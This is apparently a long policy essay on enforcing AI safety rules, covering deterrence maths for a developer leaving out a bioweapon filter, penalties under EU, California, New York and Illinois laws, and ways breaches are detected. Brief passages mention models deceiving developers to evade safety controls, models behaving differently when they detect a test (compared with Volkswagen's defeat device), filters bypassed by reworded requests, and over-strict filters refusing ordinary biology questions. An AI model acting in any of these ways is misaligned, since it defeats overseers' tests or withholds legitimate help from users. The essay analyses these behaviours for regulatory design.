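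Other scores are probably too generous. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that make neither passed automatically. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also don't measure how much the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, for example, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway.

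At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, several of them also White House signatories, promised not to develop or deploy AI systems whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. The Midas Project, which tracks these promises, found in February 2025 that most signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had fallen short of the full commitment, according to its press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

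Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the summit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these against risk management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young industry.

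These scores measure the quality of companies' promises, whereas Wang and colleagues measured whether companies had kept them. This can be hard to judge, as Stelling and colleagues found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell. Vague frameworks also weaken laws that rely on them, such as California's SB 53.

### A European code and an American accord

Governments can also ask companies to sign a common text. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, and signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the binding AI Act. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance in some other way.

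No such law backs the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on September 29, 2026. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the one-page text describes four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check these controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and give oversight to an independent board committee. The accord does not name a common auditor or specify a testing method.

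The table compares the code and the accord. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names the code's signatories, and the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names the accord's.

| | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, among others; xAI for the safety and security chapter only | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
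| Notable company that did not sign | Meta | Microsoft |
| Binding law behind it | AI Act | None |
| Possible penalty | Fine under the AI Act | None stated |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and safety advocates replied that this does not make it enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The wording is weak even for a voluntary promise, since the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, whose author worked on binding national-security agreements with companies, says government lawyers would strike out both words because nobody could ever prove a breach. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and set standards.

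Those meetings could still matter, since the text allows for its measures to become law later. Illinois has already put one of these measures, the independent audit, into law.

Suppose the developer in the running example signs both texts and then removes its filter to please customers. Under the accord, the outside auditor might notice and tell the board committee, but if the directors had approved the change, they could leave the filter off. In Europe, the AI Office could ask how the developer now controls the risk of biological weapons. If the developer had no good answer, it could face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $600 million, even if it withdrew from the code.

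## How large a penalty must be to deter

Whether the threat of a $600 million fine would stop the developer from removing its filter depends on how much it would gain and how likely the fine is. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) showed how to combine the two. It assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by spending their time and money in other ways. The theory explains offences by the offender's costs and benefits rather than by unusual motives, so it applies to a respectable company as well as to a burglar.

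### The deterrence condition

Let *g* be what a developer gains from a breach, and *F* the penalty. The gain may be a saving, as when a factory does without pollution-control equipment, an example from Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. Let *p* be the sanction probability, the chance that an authority finds the breach and penalises it. A developer that breaks the rule keeps *g* if it escapes and has *g* − *F* if it doesn't, so its average result is

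(1 − *p*)*g* + *p*(*g* − *F*) = *g* − *pF*.

A developer that complies gets neither the gain nor the penalty. If it is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average result, it has no reason to break the rule when

*pF* ≥ *g*, or equivalently *F* ≥ *g*/*p*.

Becker's own formula uses utility instead of money, which allows for attitudes to risk. A developer that dislikes risk will comply at a somewhat lower fine, and one that likes risk will need a higher one. Becker cited studies of seven serious crimes, including robbery and burglary, in which the chance of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of the punishment. In his theory, this implies that the offenders liked risk. We can infer little about AI companies from these studies. Directors who would lose their jobs after a huge fine may be cautious, while a start-up that will fail unless it catches up with its rivals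 may be willing to gamble.

A breach is punished only if someone reviews the developer's conduct, the review finds the breach, and the authority then imposes a sanction. Suppose the chance of a review is 50%, the chance that a review finds the breach is 50%, and the chance that a sanction follows is 80%. The chance of punishment is then *p* = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. Punishing every breach found would raise *p* only to 0.25, whereas reviewing every model would raise it to 0.4.

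### What would protect the filter

If leaving out the filter saves $50 million and *p* is 0.2, the penalty must be at least $250 million. But early release can be worth far more. If the filter would cause a three-month delay in releasing a model that brings in $2 billion a year, leaving it out gains the developer about $500 million, and the penalty must be at least $2.5 billion. The table compares these amounts with the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 and with an EU fine of 3% of the developer's $20 billion turnover.

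| Penalty | Amount | Expected cost at *p* = 0.2 | Deters a $50 million gain? | Deters a $500 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | $0.2 million | No | No |
| EU fine of 3% of turnover | $600 million | $120 million | Yes | No |

Better detection would help the EU much more than California. The EU fine would deter the $50 million gain if *p* was above about 8%, and the $500 million gain if *p* was above 83%. California's $1 million penalty would not deter even the $50 million gain at any *p*, because a developer that was certain to pay it would still come out $49 million ahead.

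The California penalty looks more adequate for the duties that make up most of SB 53, such as publishing risk reports. If a report costs $150,000 to write and publish, an expected penalty of $200,000 is enough to make a developer comply. The penalty is too small to enforce the expensive promises a developer may make in its safety framework, such as a promise to install the filter.

These amounts are maximums, and an authority may impose less. The EU would have to fine the developer at least 1.25% of its turnover to reach $250 million. A 1% fine would have an expected cost of only $40 million, so the developer would leave the filter out.

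An authority may also find more than one violation. Suppose the developer releases five models without the promised filter and makes a false statement about each. California's attorney general might count ten violations, with penalties of up to $10 million in total, or an expected $2 million. A $250 million penalty would require 250 violations, each fined at the maximum. That many violations would be plausible if each day counted separately, but unlikely if they were counted by model.

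A developer also acts on its own estimate of *p*, which may be too low. If it trusts its lawyers and puts *p* at 0.05, the fine needed to deter it rises to $1 billion. A delayed fine also deters less. If the developer can earn 10% a year on its money and expects to pay four years after the breach, the fine must be about $366 million, because $250 million set aside at the time of the breach would grow to that much.

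### The penalties in four AI laws

The EU AI Act sets its maximum fines as a share of worldwide annual turnover or a fixed sum. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum for general-purpose models at 3% or €15 million, and notes that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. The other EU figures in the table come from Article 99 as the EU adopted it in 2024.

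The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets one maximum for each violation, while New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* triples the maximum after the first violation. Latham & Watkins give the same two maximums for Illinois. The figures for daily penalties come from PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* and, for Illinois, from a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft.

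| Law | Breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Prohibited practices, which now include sexual deepfake systems | 7% of turnover or €35 million |
| EU AI Act | Most other duties, including those for general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act | Giving national authorities misleading information | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| California SB 53 | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, or breach of the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation |
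| New York RAISE Act | The same four kinds of breach | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Violations of the act | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| New York and Illinois | No current disclosure statement | $1,000 a day |

The EU limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized companies that break a prohibition. The maker of a "nudification" app with yearly sales of €2 million therefore faces a fine of at most €140,000. At *p* = 0.2 the expected cost is €28,000, which the app could easily earn back.

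New York's higher rate for later violations makes little difference to the filter, because a developer would need 84 violations at the maximum rates to owe $250 million. The daily penalty for not filing a disclosure statement suits its purpose better. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the statement contains little more than the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so a developer would save almost nothing by refusing to file, and a year's refusal could cost it $365,000.

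In California and New York, these penalties apply only to large developers. California's SB 53 forbids every frontier developer to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty section covers only those with revenues above $500 million. A company with $400 million in revenue that lied about its model's catastrophic risk would break the law without facing a civil penalty under it, though another law might impose one. Only the attorney general, not private citizens, can sue for these penalties.

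Lawmakers in both states considered larger amounts. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. New York State's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), the RAISE Act as first enacted, allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. None of these penalties alone would have been enough to protect the filter.

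SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes SB 1047's penalties as up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximums would be $100 million and $300 million. At *p* = 0.2, only the higher penalty would have had an expected cost above $50 million.

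### Three limits on what a fine can do

Becker showed that if lawmakers can choose any fine and offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and fine them enormously. Cutting the probability of being caught, *p*, from 0.2 to 0.002 and raising the fine from $250 million to $25 billion leaves the expected penalty at $50 million and saves the government nearly all the cost of catching offenders. Becker thought this saving might explain why Britain and America tended to punish severely but convict rarely in the 18th and 19th centuries.

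The first limit on this policy is that a company can't pay more than it owns, which Steven Shavell named the "judgment-proof problem". Suppose a start-up has assets of $100 million and saves $50 million by leaving out the filter. It can pay at most $150 million, even if it still has the savings when the authority catches it. At *p* = 0.2 the expected fine is at most $30 million, which is less than the start-up saves, so it breaks the rule however large the official fine is. The authority would have to raise *p* to at least a third, or require a deposit before release that the start-up would forfeit if it broke the rule.

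A large developer could exploit the same limit by releasing its riskiest model through a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law made the parent company pay too. The law can also cap a fine well below what a developer could pay. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and only $100 million in sales could easily pay $250 million, yet its maximum EU fine for breaching the duties on general-purpose models would be €15 million.

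Very high fines for every breach also remove the reason to prefer a lesser one. Economists call the effect of penalties on this choice "marginal deterrence". Suppose a developer can install the full filter, install a weak one and save $30 million, or install none and save $50 million. Both breaches carry a fine of $200 million, the most the developer can pay, and *p* is 0.2, so each has an expected penalty of $40 million. Compared with full compliance, the weak filter leaves the developer $10 million worse off and no filter leaves it $10 million better off, so the developer installs none.

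If the government lowers the fine for a weak filter to $50 million, the expected penalty for that breach falls to $10 million. The developer then gains $20 million from installing the weak filter and $10 million from installing no filter, so it installs the weak one. The lower fine makes the public safer, but only because no feasible fine deters both breaches. If the developer could pay $250 million, fining it that much for either breach would make it install the full filter.

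The same problem arises with lying. If leaving out the filter already carries the maximum penalty, a developer may as well deceive the inspectors too, because doing so lowers *p* without raising the penalty. A law should therefore penalize concealment separately. SB 53 treats a false statement as its own violation, but an added penalty of at most $1 million would not deter a developer with $50 million at stake.

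Finally, a fine cannot bring back people killed in a catastrophe, and a $600 million fine is only 0.06% of the $1 trillion in damage from the biological attack in the running example. The threat of a penalty has to prevent the breach, so the penalty must apply to the breach itself, whether or not an attack follows. Suppose the authority could punish the missing filter only after an attack, and leaving it out added a 1 in 10,000 chance of one. Then *p* would be at most 0.0001, and the fine would have to be at least $500 billion, or 25 years of the developer's turnover. If the developer could pay only $20 billion, its expected penalty for the breach would be at most $2 million.

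### Sanctions other than fines

Besides fining a developer, a government can threaten to take its model off the market. Stan reports that the European Commission can restrict access to a general-purpose model. If European customers accounted for $500 million of a model's $2 billion in yearly sales, a one-year ban would be a heavy penalty. The loss from a ban grows with the model's popularity, as does the gain from releasing it early. A ban can also hurt a start-up that has no money to pay a fine.

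A ban also stops further use of the model, provided nobody outside the company has a copy. But it harms customers who did nothing wrong. A hospital may have built its record-keeping around the model, and an authority that knows this may be slow to impose one.

A court order can be narrower, such as an order to install the filter within 30 days. This fixes the problem while customers keep the model, and a developer that defies the order risks further penalties. An order alone is a weak deterrent, because a developer that expects nothing worse can leave the filter out until a court makes it comply. SB 53 expressly provides for court orders only for retaliation against whistleblowers, though it preserves the remedies available under other laws.

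Requiring a developer to surrender its profits does not deter violations unless the authority is sure to catch them. The developer breaks even when caught and keeps the full gain when it escapes. With a gain *g* of $50 million and a probability of being caught *p* of 0.2, it still expects to gain $40 million. The authority could add a fine of $200 million, which would bring the total penalty to the $250 million needed to cancel the expected gain.

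Lawmakers can make better use of profits by setting the fine as a multiple of them. A fine of five times the gain deters a risk-neutral developer at *p* = 0.2 whether it gained $50 million or $500 million, so lawmakers don't have to estimate the gain in advance. The authority must still prove the gain afterwards, which is difficult when it came from launching before a rival, because nobody knows how many customers the developer would have won by launching three months later.

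A developer ordered to delete a model loses both the money it spent on training and the model's future sales. If replacing the model would cost $1 billion, the threat has an expected cost of at least $200 million at *p* = 0.2. Deletion makes most sense when the breach occurred in training, for example if the developer used stolen medical records, because the developer would otherwise keep the benefit of the theft. It is wasteful when the breach is a missing filter that engineers could add in a few weeks. An inspector would also struggle to prove that no copy survived, or that the developer had not already used the model's outputs to train another.

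All these sanctions fall on the company, although a person decides to break the rule. An executive might earn a $2 million bonus by releasing the model on time without the filter, and leave before the authority fines the company. At *p* = 0.2, it would take a personal penalty of $10 million to cancel that gain. Many executives couldn't pay it, so the judgment-proof problem applies to them too.

Unlike a fine, a prison sentence is not limited by what the offender owns. Becker measured its cost to the offender as lost earnings plus the value of lost freedom and consumption, so the same sentence generally costs a highly paid executive more than someone who earns less. The public also pays for prison buildings and guards, whereas a fine transfers money from the offender to the public.

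Polinsky and Shavell show how the threat of prison could nevertheless cost little. If the state is certain to punish anyone who falls below a set standard, punishes nobody else, and imposes a long enough sentence, everyone meets the standard and nobody goes to prison. This would suit a clear rule, such as a ban on lying to inspectors. It would be harsh to enforce a duty to install "adequate" safeguards this way, since an honest executive could misjudge what a court would later consider adequate. Criminal cases also usually require stronger proof than civil ones, which lowers *p*, and in a large company it may be unclear who made the decision.

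### The case against very high penalties

A very high penalty can discourage developers from doing useful work, even if they intend to obey the rule. Suppose an authority wrongly punishes compliant developers 2% of the time. A $2.5 billion fine, the amount needed to deter the $500 million gain, would cost a careful developer $50 million on average. A developer that expected to earn $40 million from a model for vaccine research would not release it.

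Such mistakes also weaken deterrence, because compliance no longer guarantees safety from punishment. If *q* is the chance of punishing a compliant developer, the condition becomes

*F* ≥ *g*/(*p* − *q*).

With *g* = $50 million, *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.02, the necessary fine rises from $250 million to about $278 million. The developer could also reduce its risk of a fine by making its filter so strict that it refused ordinary biology questions, but students and doctors would then lose a useful tool.

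A penalty can be too high even if the authority never makes a mistake. When enforcement is certain, Polinsky and Shavell's ideal fine equals the harm, as a Pigouvian tax does. When it is uncertain, the ideal fine is the harm divided by *p*, the probability of enforcement. The filter prevents an expected harm of $100 million, so at *p* = 0.2 the ideal fine is $500 million. A $1 billion fine would make a developer with an unusual model spend $200 million on a filter to prevent $100 million of harm.

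This objection is weaker for a catastrophe that society would pay more than the expected loss to avoid. It also assumes that the developer's savings count as a benefit to society. Polinsky and Shavell note that some economists would not count offenders' gains from harmful acts. If those gains don't count, the case for a higher penalty is stronger. Lawmakers who ban something may reasonably take this view, since they have already decided that nobody should do it, even if willing to pay.

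In practice, a company will also spend more on fighting a larger penalty, and officials and judges may be more reluctant to impose it, especially if it would bankrupt a company with thousands of employees. Suppose that raising the fine from $250 million to $1 billion reduces the chance of a sanction after a proven breach from 80% to 16%. Then *p* falls from 0.2 to 0.04 and the expected penalty falls from $50 million to $40 million, so the higher fine would deter less.

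The government could instead raise *p*. At *p* = 0.8, a fine of $62.5 million would be enough to deter a company from going without the $50 million filter. Even the start-up with $100 million in assets could pay that, and officials would probably be more willing to impose it. But the government would have to pay for enough skilled inspectors to find most breaches, which is the expense that Becker's enormous fines were meant to avoid.

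## How breaches are detected

Adding inspectors raises *p* only if they can find out what a developer has done. The developer knows how it built its model, which tests it ran and what the results were, while the regulator knows mostly what the developer has told it. How much this information gap matters depends on the breach.

Users can detect some breaches by testing the product. In the running example, anyone with access to the model can ask for help making a biological weapon and see whether a filter blocks the answer. Other breaches are visible only inside the company. The developer might install the filter, find in a private test that a simple trick gets past it one time in three, and leave this result out of its published report, while users see a filter that seems to work. Outsiders would find it just as hard to learn that staff were running an unfiltered model in-house.

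The probability of detection, *p*, differs between breaches. If *p* is 0.8 for a missing filter and 0.02 for a hidden test result, a $250 million penalty has an expected cost of $200 million for the first breach and $5 million for the second. If a regulator checks only products, developers may shift to misconduct that those checks are unlikely to detect.

### Published documents and incident reports

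The easiest information to obtain is what developers must publish about themselves. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers in California can put the required details in a system card, a document that many companies already release with a new model. Outsiders can then compare the developer's claims with the product.

Publication also makes some lies punishable under California's SB 53. The law firm ZwillGen notes that these include a large developer's materially false claim that it follows its own safety framework. But readers need other evidence to recognise a false statement, because a report claiming that the filter passed every test would look the same even if the developer had hidden a failure. Documents are therefore most useful alongside a leak, an audit or an accident.

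Regulators learn from incident reports that something has already gone wrong. Critical safety incidents under California's SB 53 include unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls. A report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly and say whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the statute's text on the legal database Counsel Stack. The usual deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. Members of the public can also report incidents.

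The state may share these reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other suitable agencies, but the public can't obtain them through a records request, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Confidentiality may make developers more candid, but it prevents independent researchers from comparing the reports with their own observations. Incident reports also miss breaches that haven't yet caused an incident, so a developer could leave out the filter for years without having anything to report.

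### When a firm would report itself

Incident reports depend on a company giving the government evidence against itself. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when this makes sense. Suppose an authority offers a reduced penalty *r* to anyone who admits a breach. A risk-neutral violator that keeps quiet expects to pay *pF*, so it does better to report when

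*r* < *pF*.

With *p* = 0.2 and *F* = $250 million, the reduced penalty must be below $50 million. A company that dislikes risk would accept a somewhat higher penalty, because it would be exchanging an uncertain penalty for a certain one.

The discount doesn't have to weaken deterrence. If *r* is just below $50 million, a violator expects to pay about the same whether it reports or not. Self-reporting saves the authority money because it doesn't have to examine those who confess. Suppose 20 out of 100 developers have broken a rule, and the authority examines one developer in five at a cost of $2 million each. Without self-reporting, it carries out 20 examinations for $40 million. If the 20 violators report themselves, it examines 16 of the remaining 80 for $32 million.

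A bigger discount would encourage confessions, but also breaches. If *r* were $10 million, the developer could leave out the $50 million filter, confess immediately and still save $40 million. In Kaplow and Shavell's analysis, the right discount is the full penalty multiplied by 1 − *p*. It should therefore be large when the authority has little evidence and small when it already has a good case, for example because an employee went to the attorney general the day before the developer confessed.

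Self-reporting needs a credible threat of detection, so the scheme fails when *p* is near zero. If the chance of a penalty for the hidden test result is 0.002, then *pF* is only $500,000. The government would have to offer a penalty below that, which is trivial for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. Confession also has costs that the government doesn't control. If the news would cost the developer $5 million in sales, it would keep quiet even if the government waived the whole penalty.

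Some violators won't report themselves even when they should. They may underestimate the chance of being caught, or not know that they have broken a rule. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that doesn't realise a chemical it uses is regulated as toxic. Similarly, an AI developer might not know that its filter fails in a language nobody tested.

A government can also punish a failure to report separately, as US law does for releases of hazardous substances. SB 53 does the same, but at *p* = 0.2 a developer has a financial reason not to report if it expects reporting to cost it more than $200,000 in lost business.

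Self-reporting saves little when an authority watches everyone anyway. Police officers at the roadside must stay there even if some drivers admit to speeding. Similarly, a regulator that tests every new model for a filter gains little when a company admits that its filter is missing. Confessions would be most valuable for hidden breaches, but *p* is lowest for those, so companies have the least reason to confess to them.

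### Demands for information and tests by regulators

A regulator can also order a company to answer questions or hand over documents, as the European Commission did with app stores over nudification apps in 2026. Such an order can cover internal test results, emails and records of who approved a release. But if the regulator asks only for the data behind the published report, rather than for every test of the filter, it might not get the hidden result. The company could also send 100,000 files and leave the regulator to find the important one, or avoid running tests whose results might embarrass it.

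A regulator that tests a model directly relies less on what the company says about it. Article 92 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

Testing can still miss rare failures. Suppose one in 1,000 ways of wording a dangerous request gets past the filter. A tester who tries 200 randomly chosen wordings has an 18% chance of finding one that works. An attacker has the same odds on each attempt, but may have months to keep trying.

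A company can also build a product to pass the test. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, as the US Environmental Protection Agency described in its September 2015 notice of violation. The cars' software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect when the car was in a laboratory emissions test, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

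Laboratory tests couldn't reveal Volkswagen's deception because the software recognised when a car was being tested. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the deception only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models for sale without an adequate explanation.

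AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. A regulator should therefore vary its tests, keep some secret and run some through ordinary customer accounts. It should also check that the model it tests is the one the public uses, since a developer could give inspectors a version with a stricter filter.

### Audits and who pays for them

An independent auditor can examine records that the public never sees. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, as Levi and colleagues explain.

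However, the state may never see the auditor's full report. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that the Illinois law gives no state body an explicit right to an unredacted copy. The developer must keep one for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so investigators might obtain it in a lawsuit. But they would first need grounds to sue, and the strongest evidence might be in the redacted passages.

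An auditor can also miss what nobody wrote down. If engineers discussed the failed test only in person, the files would show nothing wrong. Interviewing staff and rerunning some of the company's tests would help.

The developer chooses and pays its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. The Illinois bill, like California's SB 813, barred fees that depend on the audit's result. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that the bill also barred auditors from having any financial interest in the developer apart from the fee. But an auditor that earns $2 million a year and hopes to keep the client for ten years still risks losing $18 million in future fees if its first report is harsh.

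A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this problem is serious and that governments can reduce it (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories usually hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

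A government could copy these changes for AI by charging developers for the audits, choosing the auditors itself and asking a second team to repeat a sample of the work. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because a pollution auditor takes a standard measurement, while an AI auditor often has to judge whether a test was good enough, and two honest auditors may disagree. There may also be few qualified auditors, and those who know most may have worked for the developer or its rivals. Random assignment would then need exceptions for conflicts of interest, and auditors who visit several competitors would have to protect each company's secrets.

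### Evaluators inside companies

An audit covers the past year, so a dangerous model may have been on sale for months before auditors examine it. An outside evaluator who works inside the company, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow, could see test results as they arrive and raise concerns before the model is released.

How much this would add to *p* depends on the terms. An evaluator who finds the hidden test result but can report it only to the company's managers may be telling them what they already know. The evaluator could do more if the contract allowed reports to the regulator without the company's permission, and if the company couldn't end the arrangement because it disliked a finding. Even then, an evaluator who shares an office with the developers for a year may come to trust them too much. Rotating evaluators regularly would reduce this risk, but each new one would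 need time to learn how the company works.

A voluntary arrangement is also weakest against a company that plans to conceal a breach, which is when the government needs it most. Such a company can refuse to admit evaluators, or keep the sensitive work where they won't see it. Evaluators can still reassure companies that are willing to comply that their rivals are complying too, provided those rivals also admit evaluators.

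### Staff who report wrongdoing

Employees are often the best source of evidence about hidden breaches, because people had to run the test and decide to leave it out. If 20 employees know about the result and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it, there is about a 46% chance that at least one will. If only two know, the chance falls to 6%. A company can therefore reduce this risk by telling fewer people, but that makes it harder for engineers to fix the filter.

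Employees may stay silent because they fear for their jobs. SB 53 lets covered employees sue a developer that retaliates against them and recover their lawyers' fees. But this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to The National Law Review. A salesperson who saw an email about the failed test would have to rely on other laws for protection.

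Illinois goes further, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and give their officers and directors a quarterly summary. Covered employees can also call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

An internal reporting channel works well when senior managers don't know about a problem and would want to fix it. If they ordered the breach, reporting it internally warns them that someone may expose it. Employees therefore need a way to reach the government directly, and the government needs officials who can tell a serious breach from a misunderstanding or a grudge.

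Money could persuade more people to risk reporting a breach. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. On a $250 million penalty, the reward would be at least $25 million, enough to make up for a lost career. The same share of California's $1 million maximum penalty would be at most $300,000, which a well-paid AI researcher might consider too little.

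### Records of computing use

Training a large model takes many chips and a lot of electricity, so data centre records can reveal work that a developer has not disclosed. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of its capacity completes about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. At that rate, 30,000 chips would need about 96 days to reach the 10^26 operations in SB 53's threshold. A cloud provider that rented this many chips to one customer for three months would know that the customer might be training a frontier model.

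President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report large computing clusters to the US government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A new reporting rule could help a regulator find developers that claim to be too small for the law to cover.

Computing records reveal much less about how safe a model is. The chips do similar work whether or not the developer later adds a filter, and hiding a test result uses no computing power. A provider may also struggle to tell whether a customer is training one large model, training many small ones or answering requests from millions of users. A developer could divide a training run between two providers so that neither saw all of it. The records are therefore more useful for deciding whom to inspect than for establishing what a developer did wrong.

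### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 in New York City shows how several methods of detection can fail at once. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no limit on how much bias an audit may reveal.

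In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked how employers were responding. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both.

These figures suggest that most employers ignored the law, but they don't prove it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether this describes its own hiring. The law might cover one employer but not another that uses the same software differently.

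An employer without a posted audit might therefore use no such tool, have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, be looking for an auditor, or have an audit it prefers to hide. The students may also have missed some documents, since employers put them in very different parts of their websites. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but can't tell which of the others are breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

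The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, which compare how often a tool favours different groups. Only nine were below 0.8, the level below which US regulators may suspect discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to keep them private, because the maximum penalty of $547,500 a year could be much smaller than the cost of a discrimination lawsuit. Employers could also avoid learning anything that might be used against them by not commissioning an audit.

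Even a published audit may be hard to interpret. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and what that evidence means.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. It called the enforcement system "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Lost complaints may be part of the reason. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY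 State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. If all 17 were real breaches, the department caught about 6% of them. At that rate, an employer that broke the law all year would pay only about $32,000 in fines on average, even if the department reviewed every employer and always imposed the maximum fine for a breach it found.

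The review could find faulty audits but not employers that had failed to post a required one, because the department chose companies from published lists of employers that had posted audits.

The department replied that it had limited resources and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence means little, because the department had hardly looked for any. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, and promised to consult the city's technology office and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and could gain from stricter enforcement, report that the department declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding breaches without them.

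The city could solve part of the problem by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses software to screen candidates and, if so, whether it thinks the law applies and why. Failing to submit a statement would itself be a breach. Some employers would still lie, but inspectors could check their statements against vendors' customer lists.

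## From a suspected breach to a sanction

An authority that suspects a breach still has to prove it, choose a remedy and defend its decision in court. The case can end without a penalty at any of these points, even if the developer did break the rule.

### The steps of a case

The table shows the stages of a case against the provider of a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act. It draws on a law firm's guide published by Mondaq and on the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

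| Step | What the authorities need | How the case can end without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | A complaint, an incident report, a leak or a news story | Nobody follows it up |
| Information request | A stated legal basis and purpose, but no evidence of a breach | The answers satisfy the AI Office, or mislead it |
| Evaluation | Gaps in the answers, or signs of a systemic risk | The model passes, or the test misses the fault |
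| Formal proceedings | Grounds to suspect a particular breach | The provider makes a binding promise to fix the problem |
| Finding | Proof that the provider broke a duty intentionally or negligently | The provider rebuts the preliminary findings |
| Remedy | Reasons based on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach | The European Commission orders changes but no fine |
| Appeal | A decision that holds up before EU judges | The judges cancel the fine |

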